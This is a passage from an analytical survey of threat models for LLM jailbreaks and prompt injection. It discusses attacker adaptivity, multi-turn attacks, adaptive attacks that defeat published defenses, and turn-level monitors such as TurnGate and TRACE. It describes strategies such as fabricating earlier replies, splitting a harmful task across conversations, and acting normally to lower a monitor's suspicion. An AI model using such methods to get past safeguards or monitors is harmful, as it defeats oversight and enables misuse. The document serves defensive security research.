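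| Assumption | Attack by Li, He and colleagues | Defense by Kuo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal signals | Hidden | Not stated |
| Replies | Visible | Visible |
| Changing earlier replies | Not allowed | Not stated |
| Returning to an earlier turn | Allowed | Not stated |
| Defense | System prompt hidden, filters not mentioned | Hidden |
| Helper models | Allowed | Not stated, but used in the tests |

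Assuming an ignorant attacker strengthens an attack paper, because an attack that works for someone who knows little also works for someone who knows more. The same assumption weakens a defense paper, since the defense may fail against a better-informed attacker. The restrictions that Li, He and colleagues put on their attacker therefore make their successes more worrying, while Kuo and colleagues' results don't cover an attacker who has studied the filter. One of the three models Kuo and colleagues protected also has publicly available weights, so its real attackers could know far more than its replies show.

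"Black-box" also understates how much information Mastermind has. Its agents first practice on a separate model and store what worked, then use it against a new target.

Changing one assumption in a threat model can change the main result. Suppose an attack works only if the model cooperates three times in a row, and the model has a 30% chance of cooperating at each step. An attacker who can only restart must get all three successes in one run. An attacker who can return to an earlier turn keeps each success and retries only the step that failed. An attacker who can write the model's earlier replies can fabricate the first two cooperative replies and needs the model to cooperate only at the last step.

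| What the attacker may do after a refusal | Average target calls per success | Chance of success within 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation | 51 | 16% |
| Return to the previous turn | 10 | 62% |
| Retry with invented earlier replies | 3.3 | 97% |

The calculation assumes that invented replies influence the model as much as real ones. On that assumption, a paper could report 16%, 62% or 97% for the same model. The 97% would apply to API users who supply their own history, but not to people in a chat window. Li, He and colleagues likewise point out that ASJA, an earlier attack, doesn't apply to standard web chatbots because it needs full control of the history.

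### How techniques spread

Once someone publishes a working technique, even an unskilled user who can copy it can do what its inventor could. In *Security Stress Test*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a publicly known jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro without modification.

What a user knows about jailbreaks depends partly on what other attackers have found and shared. Suppose 1,000 people look for a new technique, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of finding one. There is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If that person posts the technique, all 1,000 can use it. An analyst who tested each person before the post would have judged nearly all of them harmless.

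A technique that takes months to implement will stay with a few teams for a while, and Davies and colleagues withheld some details of theirs to slow its spread. But the output of a difficult technique can be easy to use. The text their attack produced also worked on questions it had not been developed for, so a user who obtained it would need none of the skill that went into finding it. Software can also spread techniques. Mastermind turns each successful practice conversation into a general description of why it worked, and its agents reuse that description on other requests.

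The curious person with ten minutes in the earlier example knows only what the replies show, but one web search could change that. A cautious analyst would assume that an unskilled user knows the best technique publicly available on a stated date, and would repeat the test when a better one appears.

### Subject expertise and the quality of answers

A successful jailbreak may still produce a wrong answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures the loss of quality as a share of the model's normal performance:

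$\text{tax} = \dfrac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a jailbreak reduces this to 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%. A high tax would give the public some protection even when the safeguards failed.

Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, but that protection is shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mainly in biology. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks put the request in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode.

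An attacker can also choose a jailbreak that reduces a model's capability less than average. The one that Davies and colleagues developed reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

Zhu and colleagues score every question and report results for the best of ten ways of prompting the model, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in *The Jailbreak Tax*, which counts only the cases where the jailbreak succeeded. Their multiple-choice questions also understate the loss, because a model that guesses among four options still scores 25%. A fall from 80% to 74% is a tax of 7.5%, but it removes about 11% of the accuracy above guessing. The tax may be larger on harder tasks. Across all the models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that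 needed the least. In a preliminary test of an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

Even an undamaged model can mislead a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group had the internet, and the other also had AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. The models frequently suggested wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but asked for the right materials at about the same rate as the others, which is what we would expect if novices couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. However, only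 nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. Participants with AI also got further through most of the procedures.

Novices gained much more on written and computer-based tasks. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so some of the models' knowledge was missing from the novices' final answers.

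Small losses in accuracy matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. A user who follows every instruction blindly gets all ten right 60% of the time. If a jailbreak makes the model lose 7.7% of its accuracy, this falls to 27%. An expert who catches and corrects half of the errors raises it to 53%. A novice can catch some errors by asking a second model, but not the ones both models make.

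## Deciding how far the user adapts

A user who knows little about a defense at first can learn about it from the replies, so the analyst has to decide how much learning to assume. Dividing attackers into static and adaptive is too coarse for this, because "adaptive" covers both a person who rewords a message after a refusal and a team that trains its own model to defeat a particular filter.

### A ladder of adaptivity

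The table lists five levels of adaptivity, starting with the lowest.

| Level | What the attacker can use when writing a message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | Only the harmful request | A published set of scripted conversations |
| Reading replies | The conversation so far | Crescendo |
| Carrying lessons over | Earlier conversations, including practice on other models | Mastermind |
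| Designing around the defense | How this defense works | An attacker who has read the paper describing the filter |
| Training against the defense | Many practice runs against this defense | An attack model retrained for one target |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, define the two lowest levels formally. A static attacker writes the whole plan from the harmful request $x$ alone:

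$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$

An interactive attacker writes each message after seeing all the earlier messages and replies:

$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\ q_{<t},\ r_{<t})$

Game theorists call the static plan an open-loop strategy and the interactive rule a feedback strategy. If an attacker could predict every reply, the two would do equally well, because the attacker could list the feedback rule's moves in advance, so reading replies helps only when they contain something the attacker didn't already know.

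The ladder does not strictly rank attackers by strength, because a team can spend weeks training a model against one chatbot and then have it send fixed messages. The threat model should therefore state separately how much the attacker can adapt before the conversation and how much during it.

### The value of reading replies

Suppose an attacker has two approaches, each of which works on a different half of all harmful requests. A conversation lasts two turns, and the first reply reveals which half the request belongs to. A fixed attacker commits to one approach in advance and succeeds on 50% of requests. An attacker who reads the first reply and then chooses the approach always succeeds. The value of adapting is the difference, 50 percentage points.

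If the first reply points to the right approach only 70% of the time, the adaptive attacker succeeds on 70% of requests, and the value of adapting falls to 20 percentage points. At 50%, adapting has no value. Making all refusals look alike helps because it gives the attacker less information about which approach to try next.

Extra attempts can replace adaptivity. A fixed attacker allowed a second conversation can try the other approach and also reach 100%, but needs three target calls on average instead of two. With ten approaches that each work on a tenth of requests, trying them in turn takes 11 calls on average, while the attacker who reads the first reply still needs two. Adaptivity therefore matters most when the provider limits attempts.

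Two attackers from the same research group allow a rough comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. The attacker in *SEMA* (2026) writes an open-loop plan, fixed before any reply arrives, which ran to seven messages in these tests. SEMA-Auto reads each reply before writing the next message and chooses when to stop. Both were trained against Llama 3.1 8B, where SEMA succeeded on 79.0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and SEMA-Auto on 77.5%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither was trained against, SEMA's success rate fell to 54.8% and SEMA-Auto's only to 76.0%. The theory predicts this, because a fixed plan suffers most when the replies are unfamiliar.

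However, much of SEMA-Auto's advantage comes from stopping at the right time. The main tests score only the last reply, so a fixed script that gets the harmful answer at turn four and a refusal at turn seven counts as a failure, although a real attacker would already have the answer. Feng and colleagues also report a score that counts success at any turn. The table gives averages over five target models on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

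| What counts as a success | SEMA (fixed plan) | SEMA-Auto (reads replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help in the last reply | 67.4% | 82.2% |
| Harmful help in any reply | 83.8% | 88.8% |

The gap shrinks from about 15 points to 5. The any-turn score slightly favors SEMA, because its longer conversations give the judge more replies to flag, but that score is closer to what matters for misuse.

Reading replies doesn't make up for weak messages either. Crescendo reads every reply but averaged 31.5% on AdvBench, compared with 74.5% for SEMA's fixed plans.

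### Commitment

A provider releases a defense, and attackers then study it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes applying a type of Stackelberg game called a security game to AI oversight. In a security game, a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, and the attacker sees the defender's strategy before choosing one to attack. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard have used security games to plan patrols.

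If $s(d,a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against defense $d$, a provider facing the best possible follower should choose

$d^* = \arg\min_d\ \max_a\ s(d,a)$

The Isaacs equation has the same order of moves within each turn, and *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) also treats each chatbot reply as a commitment. Deployment is a much longer commitment, because the attacker can study the same defense for months.

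Commitment can reverse the ranking of two defenses. Suppose a provider is choosing between two filters and there are two attacks, one old and one new.

| | Old attack succeeds | New attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1% | 50% |
| Filter B | 30% | 30% |

On a test set that contains only the old attack, filter A looks thirty times better. An attacker who studies the deployed filter and picks the stronger attack will succeed 50% of the time against A and 30% against B, so B is the better choice.

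*Beyond Best Response* (2026) analyzes followers who are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. In the standard version of this rule, the probability of choosing attack $a$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda s(d,a)}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches the best response. A nearly random attacker would succeed about 25.5% of the time against filter A and 30% against B, so A is again the better choice. B becomes better once the attacker picks the new attack more than about 59% of the time.

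A leader can also commit to a random choice, so that the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome. Suppose one filter stops only attack A and another stops only attack B. If the provider always uses the same filter, the attacker chooses the attack it misses and always wins. If the provider picks a filter at random for each conversation, the attacker wins half the time. Those odds may deter someone at an airport who gets only one try. But a chatbot user who opens ten conversations succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%, so randomizing helps little unless the provider also limits retries.

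### Twelve defenses tested by adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who respond to the defense. For most of these defenses, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defense with a method they thought likely to break it.

The attacks used four kinds of search. Gradient-based search uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. In reinforcement learning, an attack model proposes inputs, receives a score for each and updates its weights. In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was human red-teaming. All four repeat a loop of proposing attacks, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the search.

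Only two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email, to make the system act against its user's wishes.

| How the defense works | Defense | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
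| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

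Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks from a standard benchmark, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Against MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate by trial and error and 95% when the researchers gave it full details of the defense. These two conditions are different levels of the ladder.

Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios used to compare people with the evolutionary search, people succeeded on 100% and the search on 69%. The 100% means that at least one person in a large, motivated group succeeded on each scenario, so a typical participant's rate could be far lower.

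These results are strong evidence against using a static test set to support a general safety claim. A low success rate on fixed attacks shows only that the defense stops those attacks, which its developers may have used to build it. Real attackers choose their attacks after the defense is built. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) similarly concludes that static, single-turn tests substantially overestimate robustness. Even a strong adaptive test can prove only that a defense is vulnerable, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work.

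Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing defenses. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate safety-critical control rooms, replays the same multi-turn attacks against every defense, so differences in the results come from the defenses, not the attacks. According to the benchmark's documentation, the replay doesn't estimate how vulnerable each defense would be to an attacker who adapts to it.

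We learn much less from the tests of the 12 defenses about attackers with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues assume plentiful computing power and say they are not studying how hard each defense is to break. Their reinforcement learning attack made 160 attempts per test case, in 32 sessions of five. Their search against the filters used each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user never sees. These results don't give a success rate for the curious person with ten target calls. Nasr and colleagues expect filters to keep blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

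### Training an attacker against one target

Feng and colleagues tested the highest levels of adaptation on stronger models. They retrained SEMA, SEMA-Auto and TRACE, another attack model that reads replies, against each of four targets: GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On HarmBench, the best of eight training-free attacks succeeded on 6.3% of requests against GPT-6 Astra. After retraining, SEMA's fixed plans reached 26.4% and SEMA-Auto reached 38.4%, so preparation accounts for more of the increase than reading replies does.

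Training doesn't always work. TRACE's success rate against GPT-6 Astra was only 3.8% after the same kind of retraining. But where training works, retries raise the success rate a lot. SEMA-Auto succeeded on 53.5% of requests against GPT-5.4 with one attempt each, and on 91.8% with ten.

These rates count only the attempts made in the final test, not the replies collected from the target during training, which a provider would see and could act on. For a hosted chatbot, an analyst who allows this much adaptation therefore needs a separate budget for training queries.

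### How much of multi-turn success is adaptation?

Multi-turn attacks usually beat single messages in published comparisons, but each extra turn gives the attacker another attempt and more context as well as a chance to adapt. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to adaptation. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time. That figure is too high if some requests are harder than others, so adaptation may still have contributed, but the comparison can't show that it did.

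MT-JailBench, by Zhang and colleagues, comes closer because it separates the writing of messages from the search budget and from the control policy, which decides when to continue, retry or restart. Starting from Crescendo, the researchers replaced one component at a time. Changing how the attack writes its messages lowered success the most, while changes to rewording and control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. With the small budget and strict judging, Crescendo and X-Teaming were the two most successful attacks against all four targets. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded on 67.3% and 59.8% of requests, and the other three on 44.7%, 19.5% and 17.6%.

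Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two attacks may make better use of the replies. The experiment can't isolate that effect, because the attacks also differ in what they write, and the three that plan ahead can still reword a message after a refusal. A cleaner test would keep the same message writer and hide the replies. Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated random runs of Crescendo's single strategy eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's pool of different strategies, so retries may be able to replace some of what looks like planning.

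Scripted conversations give further evidence that extra turns can help an attacker who doesn't adapt during the conversation. The messages in each *MultiBreak* script are fixed, yet 75% or 80% of the scripts, depending on the judge, succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini in a single attempt. But the developers kept the scripts that had worked well on other models, so adaptation took place before the test. Their single-turn comparison also used a different attack generator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns.

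In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the 537 successful conversations from the 2024 human jailbreak study and combined the user's messages from each into a single message, using three fixed layouts.

| Target model | Original conversation | Three single-message layouts | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
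| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The headline result, that single messages beat conversations on every model, uses the best of three layouts and so compares three attempts with one. Taken separately, the layouts did better than the conversation in six of the 12 comparisons and worse in the other six. This even split is still surprising, because the single message contains none of the model's earlier replies. Neither side of the comparison had an adaptive attacker, because the researchers only replayed messages that people had written months earlier while adapting to other models.

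Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much of a conversation an attack needs once somebody has found it. They took successful automated attacks, dropped the earliest messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that gets back to the original result:

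$H = \min\{\, k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon \,\}$

Here $v$ is the original harmfulness score, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score after replaying the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The horizon averaged 51% of the conversation, or about two and a half messages, over 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming. Replies are partly random and the definition takes the shortest replay that works, so a lucky short replay can make the horizon look shorter than it usually is. Wei and colleagues note that the attacker may still have needed the dropped messages to find the later ones.

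Other evidence suggests that accumulated history does weaken a model's safety. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a test attack that gives the model a role at the start and maintains it throughout. Against Llama 3 8B, STAR succeeded on 94% of requests. Removing the accumulated history lowered this rate by 25.5 points, the largest drop from removing any one component, and removing the ability to retry after a setback lowered it by 19.7 points. In a separate test that kept the final question the same, the model complied less often when the researchers shuffled the earlier turns, cut them short or inserted a refusal.

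These findings are compatible because the studies hold different things fixed. Ha and colleagues and Wei and colleagues keep messages that a search has already shaped, and these may contain the context they need. Li, Zhang and colleagues keep only the final question, which depends on a scenario from earlier in the conversation. The type of attack also matters, since Ha and colleagues found that some tactics became stronger in a single message, while others, such as asking the model to continue after a refusal, seemed to need separate turns.

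More history doesn't always help the attacker, either. In STAR's tests, keeping the last two parts of the conversation produced less compliance than keeping only the last one. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns. Success rose by 8.8 points on average when the attack continued from the full conversation, and by 17.4 points when it restarted from the shortest history that recovered its best result. Finding that history took extra calls to the target model. Earlier refusals may explain part of the difference, since inserting refusals in STAR's tests made the model more likely to refuse later.

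A limit on conversation length may therefore prevent an attacker from discovering a working sequence without preventing its reuse, because someone who finds the sequence elsewhere may need only its last few messages.

### When the defender adapts too

Providers can also learn, by patching a filter after they notice an attack or by retraining the model. The attacker then has to respond to a new defense, so the one-shot game becomes a repeated one. In the repeated game, it matters how long each break lasts as well as whether a defense is broken.

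Suppose attackers take $S$ days to find a working attack after each patch, and the provider takes $D$ days to notice and fix it. The chatbot is then vulnerable for a share of the time equal to

$\dfrac{D}{S + D}$

With $S = 10$ and $D = 5$, this is 33%. If the provider fixes attacks in two days, the figure falls to 17%. If the attackers use lessons from earlier rounds to find the next attack in two days, while the provider still takes five days to fix it, the figure rises to 71%. In all three cases, the defense would fail an adaptive test like those Nasr and colleagues ran.

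Patching quickly matters most against people who need continued access, because someone who wants a single answer needs only one gap. Using an attack may reveal it to the provider, so an attacker with a valuable one has a reason to save it for an important request. That reason doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public, because the provider can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

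A provider that patches only against the latest attack may replace a filter that stops one attack with a filter that stops another. Attackers can then return to the old attack, and the cycle can repeat. Testing every patch against all past attacks prevents this, and a static test set works well for such testing. Adding a new block for every attack also prevents the cycle, but each block may stop more legitimate requests.

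Retraining on past attacks has limits. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all trained on examples of attacks, and all three failed when the attacks changed. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier research on image classifiers, where training produced meaningful robustness only if it kept searching for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. For a chatbot, that would mean training the defense against an attacker that also keeps learning.

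*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* calls the effectiveness of a defense a "moving equilibrium" between attackers, defenders and evaluators. "Equilibrium" may be too optimistic, since effectiveness need not settle while attackers keep finding new kinds of attacks. A success rate measured against one version of a defense can become outdated when either side learns something, even if the other side changes nothing.

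## Allowing for users who are not attackers

A provider that adds a new block after every attack will end up refusing many people who meant no harm. The game and the budget calculations can't account for these mistaken refusals, because every user in them is an attacker. That assumption is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know whether an attacker could succeed. It is wrong for a designer deciding how a chatbot should treat everyone, because the best policy would then be to refuse every request. The model of the user has to count over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, as a loss.

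The loss is easy to see in cybersecurity, where defenders need the same tools as attackers. A security team, for example, runs a port scanner to find the open entry points on its network and close them. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe the testing that the AI company Scale does for developers. They write that the people who ask AI platforms for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

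Refusing a request may also prevent little harm, because an attacker can take it to a more permissive model. Scale sent 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive, which has open weights, gave usable offensive help on 44% of them, while the two strictest did so on under 1%. This argument is weaker for help that only the best models can give.

### Updating on warning signs

A better model gives each user a type, hostile or ordinary, which the user knows and the chatbot doesn't. Game theorists call this a game of incomplete information. The chatbot starts from the share of users it expects to be hostile and revises that estimate each turn. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability of hostility after turn $t$, Bayes' rule gives

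$\dfrac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \dfrac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}} \times \dfrac{\Pr(e_t \mid \text{hostile},\, H_{t-1})}{\Pr(e_t \mid \text{ordinary},\, H_{t-1})}$

where $e_t$ is the new evidence and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often hostile users produce this evidence than ordinary ones do.

Suppose one user in 1,000 is hostile, and a warning sign appears in 95% of hostile conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. Although the likelihood ratio is 95, ordinary users still produce most of the warnings because there are so many more of them. The table covers a million conversations, one per user.

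| | Hostile | Ordinary | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| One warning sign | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent signs | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Two signs, correlated among ordinary users | 903 | 4,995 | 15% |
| Two independent signs, attackers imitating ordinary users | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A chatbot that refused after one sign of hostility would refuse about ten ordinary users for every hostile one. If it waited for a second, independent sign, it would be right nine times in ten. The overall share of users who are hostile matters as much as the quality of the sign. If one user in 100 is hostile, a single sign makes hostility 49% likely, but if one in 10,000 is hostile, the same sign makes it only about 1% likely.

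Whether 9% is enough to justify a refusal depends on the stakes. Refusing is the better choice when

$p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_r$

where $C_h$ is the cost of helping a hostile user and $C_r$ the cost of refusing an ordinary one. At 9%, the chatbot should refuse if helping the hostile user would be more than about ten times as bad. That could easily be true of a question about a pathogen and false of one about a port scanner. An analyst who treats every user as hostile has set $p$ to 1, and then $C_r$ no longer affects the decision.

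Providers can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate as a key measure of a monitor's performance.

### Why a second sign may add little

The probability of hostility rises from 9% to 90% only if the two signs are independent among users of the same type, and signs in a conversation rarely are. A nurse who asks about lethal doses may trigger one warning for the topic and another for the follow-up question, both for the same innocent reason. If half of the ordinary users who show one sign also show the other, two signs make hostility only 15% likely. If the signs always occur together among ordinary users, the second adds almost nothing. The formula accounts for this dependence because each likelihood depends on the conversation so far,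 but a filter that multiplies the scores of separate detectors does not.

Attackers can also learn to show the signs less often. In the last row of the table, hostile users show each sign only 10% of the time, and two signs bring the estimate back to 9%. Showing no signs at all is worse for the defender. If attackers normally show a sign 95% of the time, a conversation without one looks about 20 times less likely to be hostile than it did at the start. An attacker who knows this can lower the chatbot's estimate by behaving normally for a while. If the chatbot also uses that estimate to narrow the predictive action bound, it then stops guarding against the messages this attacker is about to send.

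A sign of an attacker therefore remains informative only if avoiding it makes the attack harder. Anyone can claim without proof to be a penetration tester, so Scale's graders ignore such claims and score what the user asked for. Giving the user a working scanner counts as a medium-severity failure if they asked to check their own code, and a critical one if they named a target. An attacker can avoid naming the target, but must then do the target-specific work themselves.

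### Robust Critics

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) presents a defense based on the user's hidden type. At each turn, a language model writes several guesses (five by default) about what the user wants. A critic, which is a small network trained to predict future reward, scores each guess, and the system picks one at random, with higher-scoring guesses more likely to be picked. The model then writes several replies suited to that guess, and the system uses another critic to choose among them in the same way, so only the critics need training.

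The reward has one part for giving benign users the help they request and another for replying harmlessly to any user. A system that always refuses loses the first part. During training, the researchers add two fixed guesses to the list, that the user is benign and that the user is malicious, so that the critic's input always includes both.

The score of a guess $z$ in conversation state $s$ combines expected value with what the paper calls regret:

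$\beta\, Q(s,z) - (1-\beta)\, \delta(s,z)$

Here $Q$ is the expected total reward, and $\delta$ is the sum, over all turns, of how far the reward exceeds that of the worst guess on the list. The default $\beta$ is 0.2, so regret gets most of the weight. This is meant to avoid guesses that work well only if the user is benign.

The published formula is slightly different. If both critics are accurate, $\delta$ equals $Q - M$, where $M$ is the total reward of the worst guess at each turn, and the score becomes $-0.6Q + 0.8M$. Of two guesses with the same $M$, the one with the lower expected reward $Q$ therefore scores higher. The paper also proves that drawing guesses by score improves the average score. Because a better score under this formula does not necessarily mean a safer or more helpful chatbot, support for the method has to come from its experiments.

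The most useful comparison adds the critics to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. CARES-18K contains medical requests, and WildJailbreak contains general ones.

| | Attacks resisted, CARES-18K | Benign users helped, CARES-18K | Attacks resisted, WildJailbreak | Benign users helped, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critics | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| Expected value only | 58.1% | 96.0% | 61.3% | 98.5% |
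| Expected value and regret | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

The regret term raised resistance by 10 to 17 points without reducing help for benign users, compared with expected value alone. On Zephyr 7B, a small open model, it raised resistance on WildJailbreak from 60.5% to 69.0% but lowered help from 99% to 90%.

All the conversations behind these results were simulated. The datasets contain single prompts, so Belaire and colleagues had a language model play a user who works toward each prompt over several turns. The simulated attackers escalated gradually but were not instructed to study or fool the critic. Hostile users were also far more common than one in 1,000, so a critic trained on this mixture may overestimate how likely real users are to be hostile.

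### Two readings of the conversation

TRACE, the defense by Miah and colleagues (unrelated to the attack model of the same name), has the model argue for both a benign and a hostile reading of the conversation before it answers. The model first lists any manipulation cues, from a set of 11 that includes appeals to authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task. It then writes the best case for each reading of the whole conversation and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. From these it derives a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, engages within limits at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

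The method draws on intelligence analysis, where analysts compare competing hypotheses to avoid settling on one too early. The middle option also makes a false alarm less harmful, since a wrongly suspected user still gets a partial answer.

Miah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this with 4,000 hostile conversations, 2,400 harmless ones, and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The average success rate of the seven attacks they also used to test the neural barrier fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The share of turns with at least one cue rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh in hostile conversations, and stayed near zero in harmless ones.

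TRACE appears to cause very few false alarms. With TRACE, the model complied fully with 93.3% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 93.0% without it. STAIR, another defense that reasons before answering, complied with only 53.1%, even though it stopped fewer attacks. But the two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and PHTest, consist of single messages, so they don't show how often TRACE would refuse a toxicologist in the tenth turn of a legitimate discussion, when several of the cues it looks for might have appeared for innocent reasons. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the list of cues could write messages that avoid them.

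### The reply that completes the harm

Another design puts less weight on who the user is. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, look for the earliest reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. For a harmful goal $g$, they define this closure turn as

$t^* = \min\{\, t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1 \,\}$

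where $x_t$ contains the conversation so far, the user's new message and the reply the chatbot is about to send. $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person. If no turn qualifies, $t^*$ is infinite and the monitor should never block.

The monitor, TurnGate, needs the proposed reply as input because the same question can be harmless if the chatbot answers in general terms and harmful if it gives the missing detail. Blocking before the closure turn denies useful answers to people who may be harmless, but blocking after it is too late. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the task as a stopping problem, with separate penalties for blocking early, missing the closure turn and blocking a benign conversation.

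An automated agent generated 8,000 hostile dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity and 8,000 benign ones that use the same technical vocabulary. The researchers trained TurnGate, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 70% of these dialogues and kept the rest for validation and testing. On held-out hostile dialogues, TurnGate blocked at the right turn in 41.4% of cases, too early in 40.9% and too late or never in 17.7%. It also blocked 16.6% of the benign dialogues. Llama Guard, a standard filter, blocked only 0.2% of the benign dialogues but missed 99.8% of the hostile ones.

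The early blocks did prevent harm, but they suggest that TurnGate often reacts to a suspicious subject before it identifies the reply that would enable harm, which would also cause false alarms. Suppose 1% of ordinary conversations resemble the benign dialogues in the test, and TurnGate never blocks the other 99%. In a million conversations, 1,000 of them with hostile users, it would stop about 820 attackers and 1,660 ordinary users.

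TurnGate is also less effective against an attacker who adapts to its blocks. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time with five adaptive attempts per request and nearly 68% of the time with 25. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity.

We can't rank the three designs by their false-alarm figures because each figure measures something different. Robust Critics failed to help 3.8% of benign users in simulated medical dialogues, TRACE did not fully comply with 6.7% of alarming single prompts, and TurnGate blocked 16.6% of benign dialogues built to resemble attacks. All three test sets are harder than everyday traffic, so the figures better reflect what security engineers or chemists would experience than what the average user would.

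### Tasks split across conversations

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by asking for each part of a task in a new conversation. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, into parts and tried them on nine models. An attack counted as a success if the combined output met at least half of the criteria for the finished project. On average, 18.7% of attacks succeeded when the parts were in one message, 26% when they were in successive messages, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Refusals also became a smaller share of the failures. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, showed no meaningful increase.

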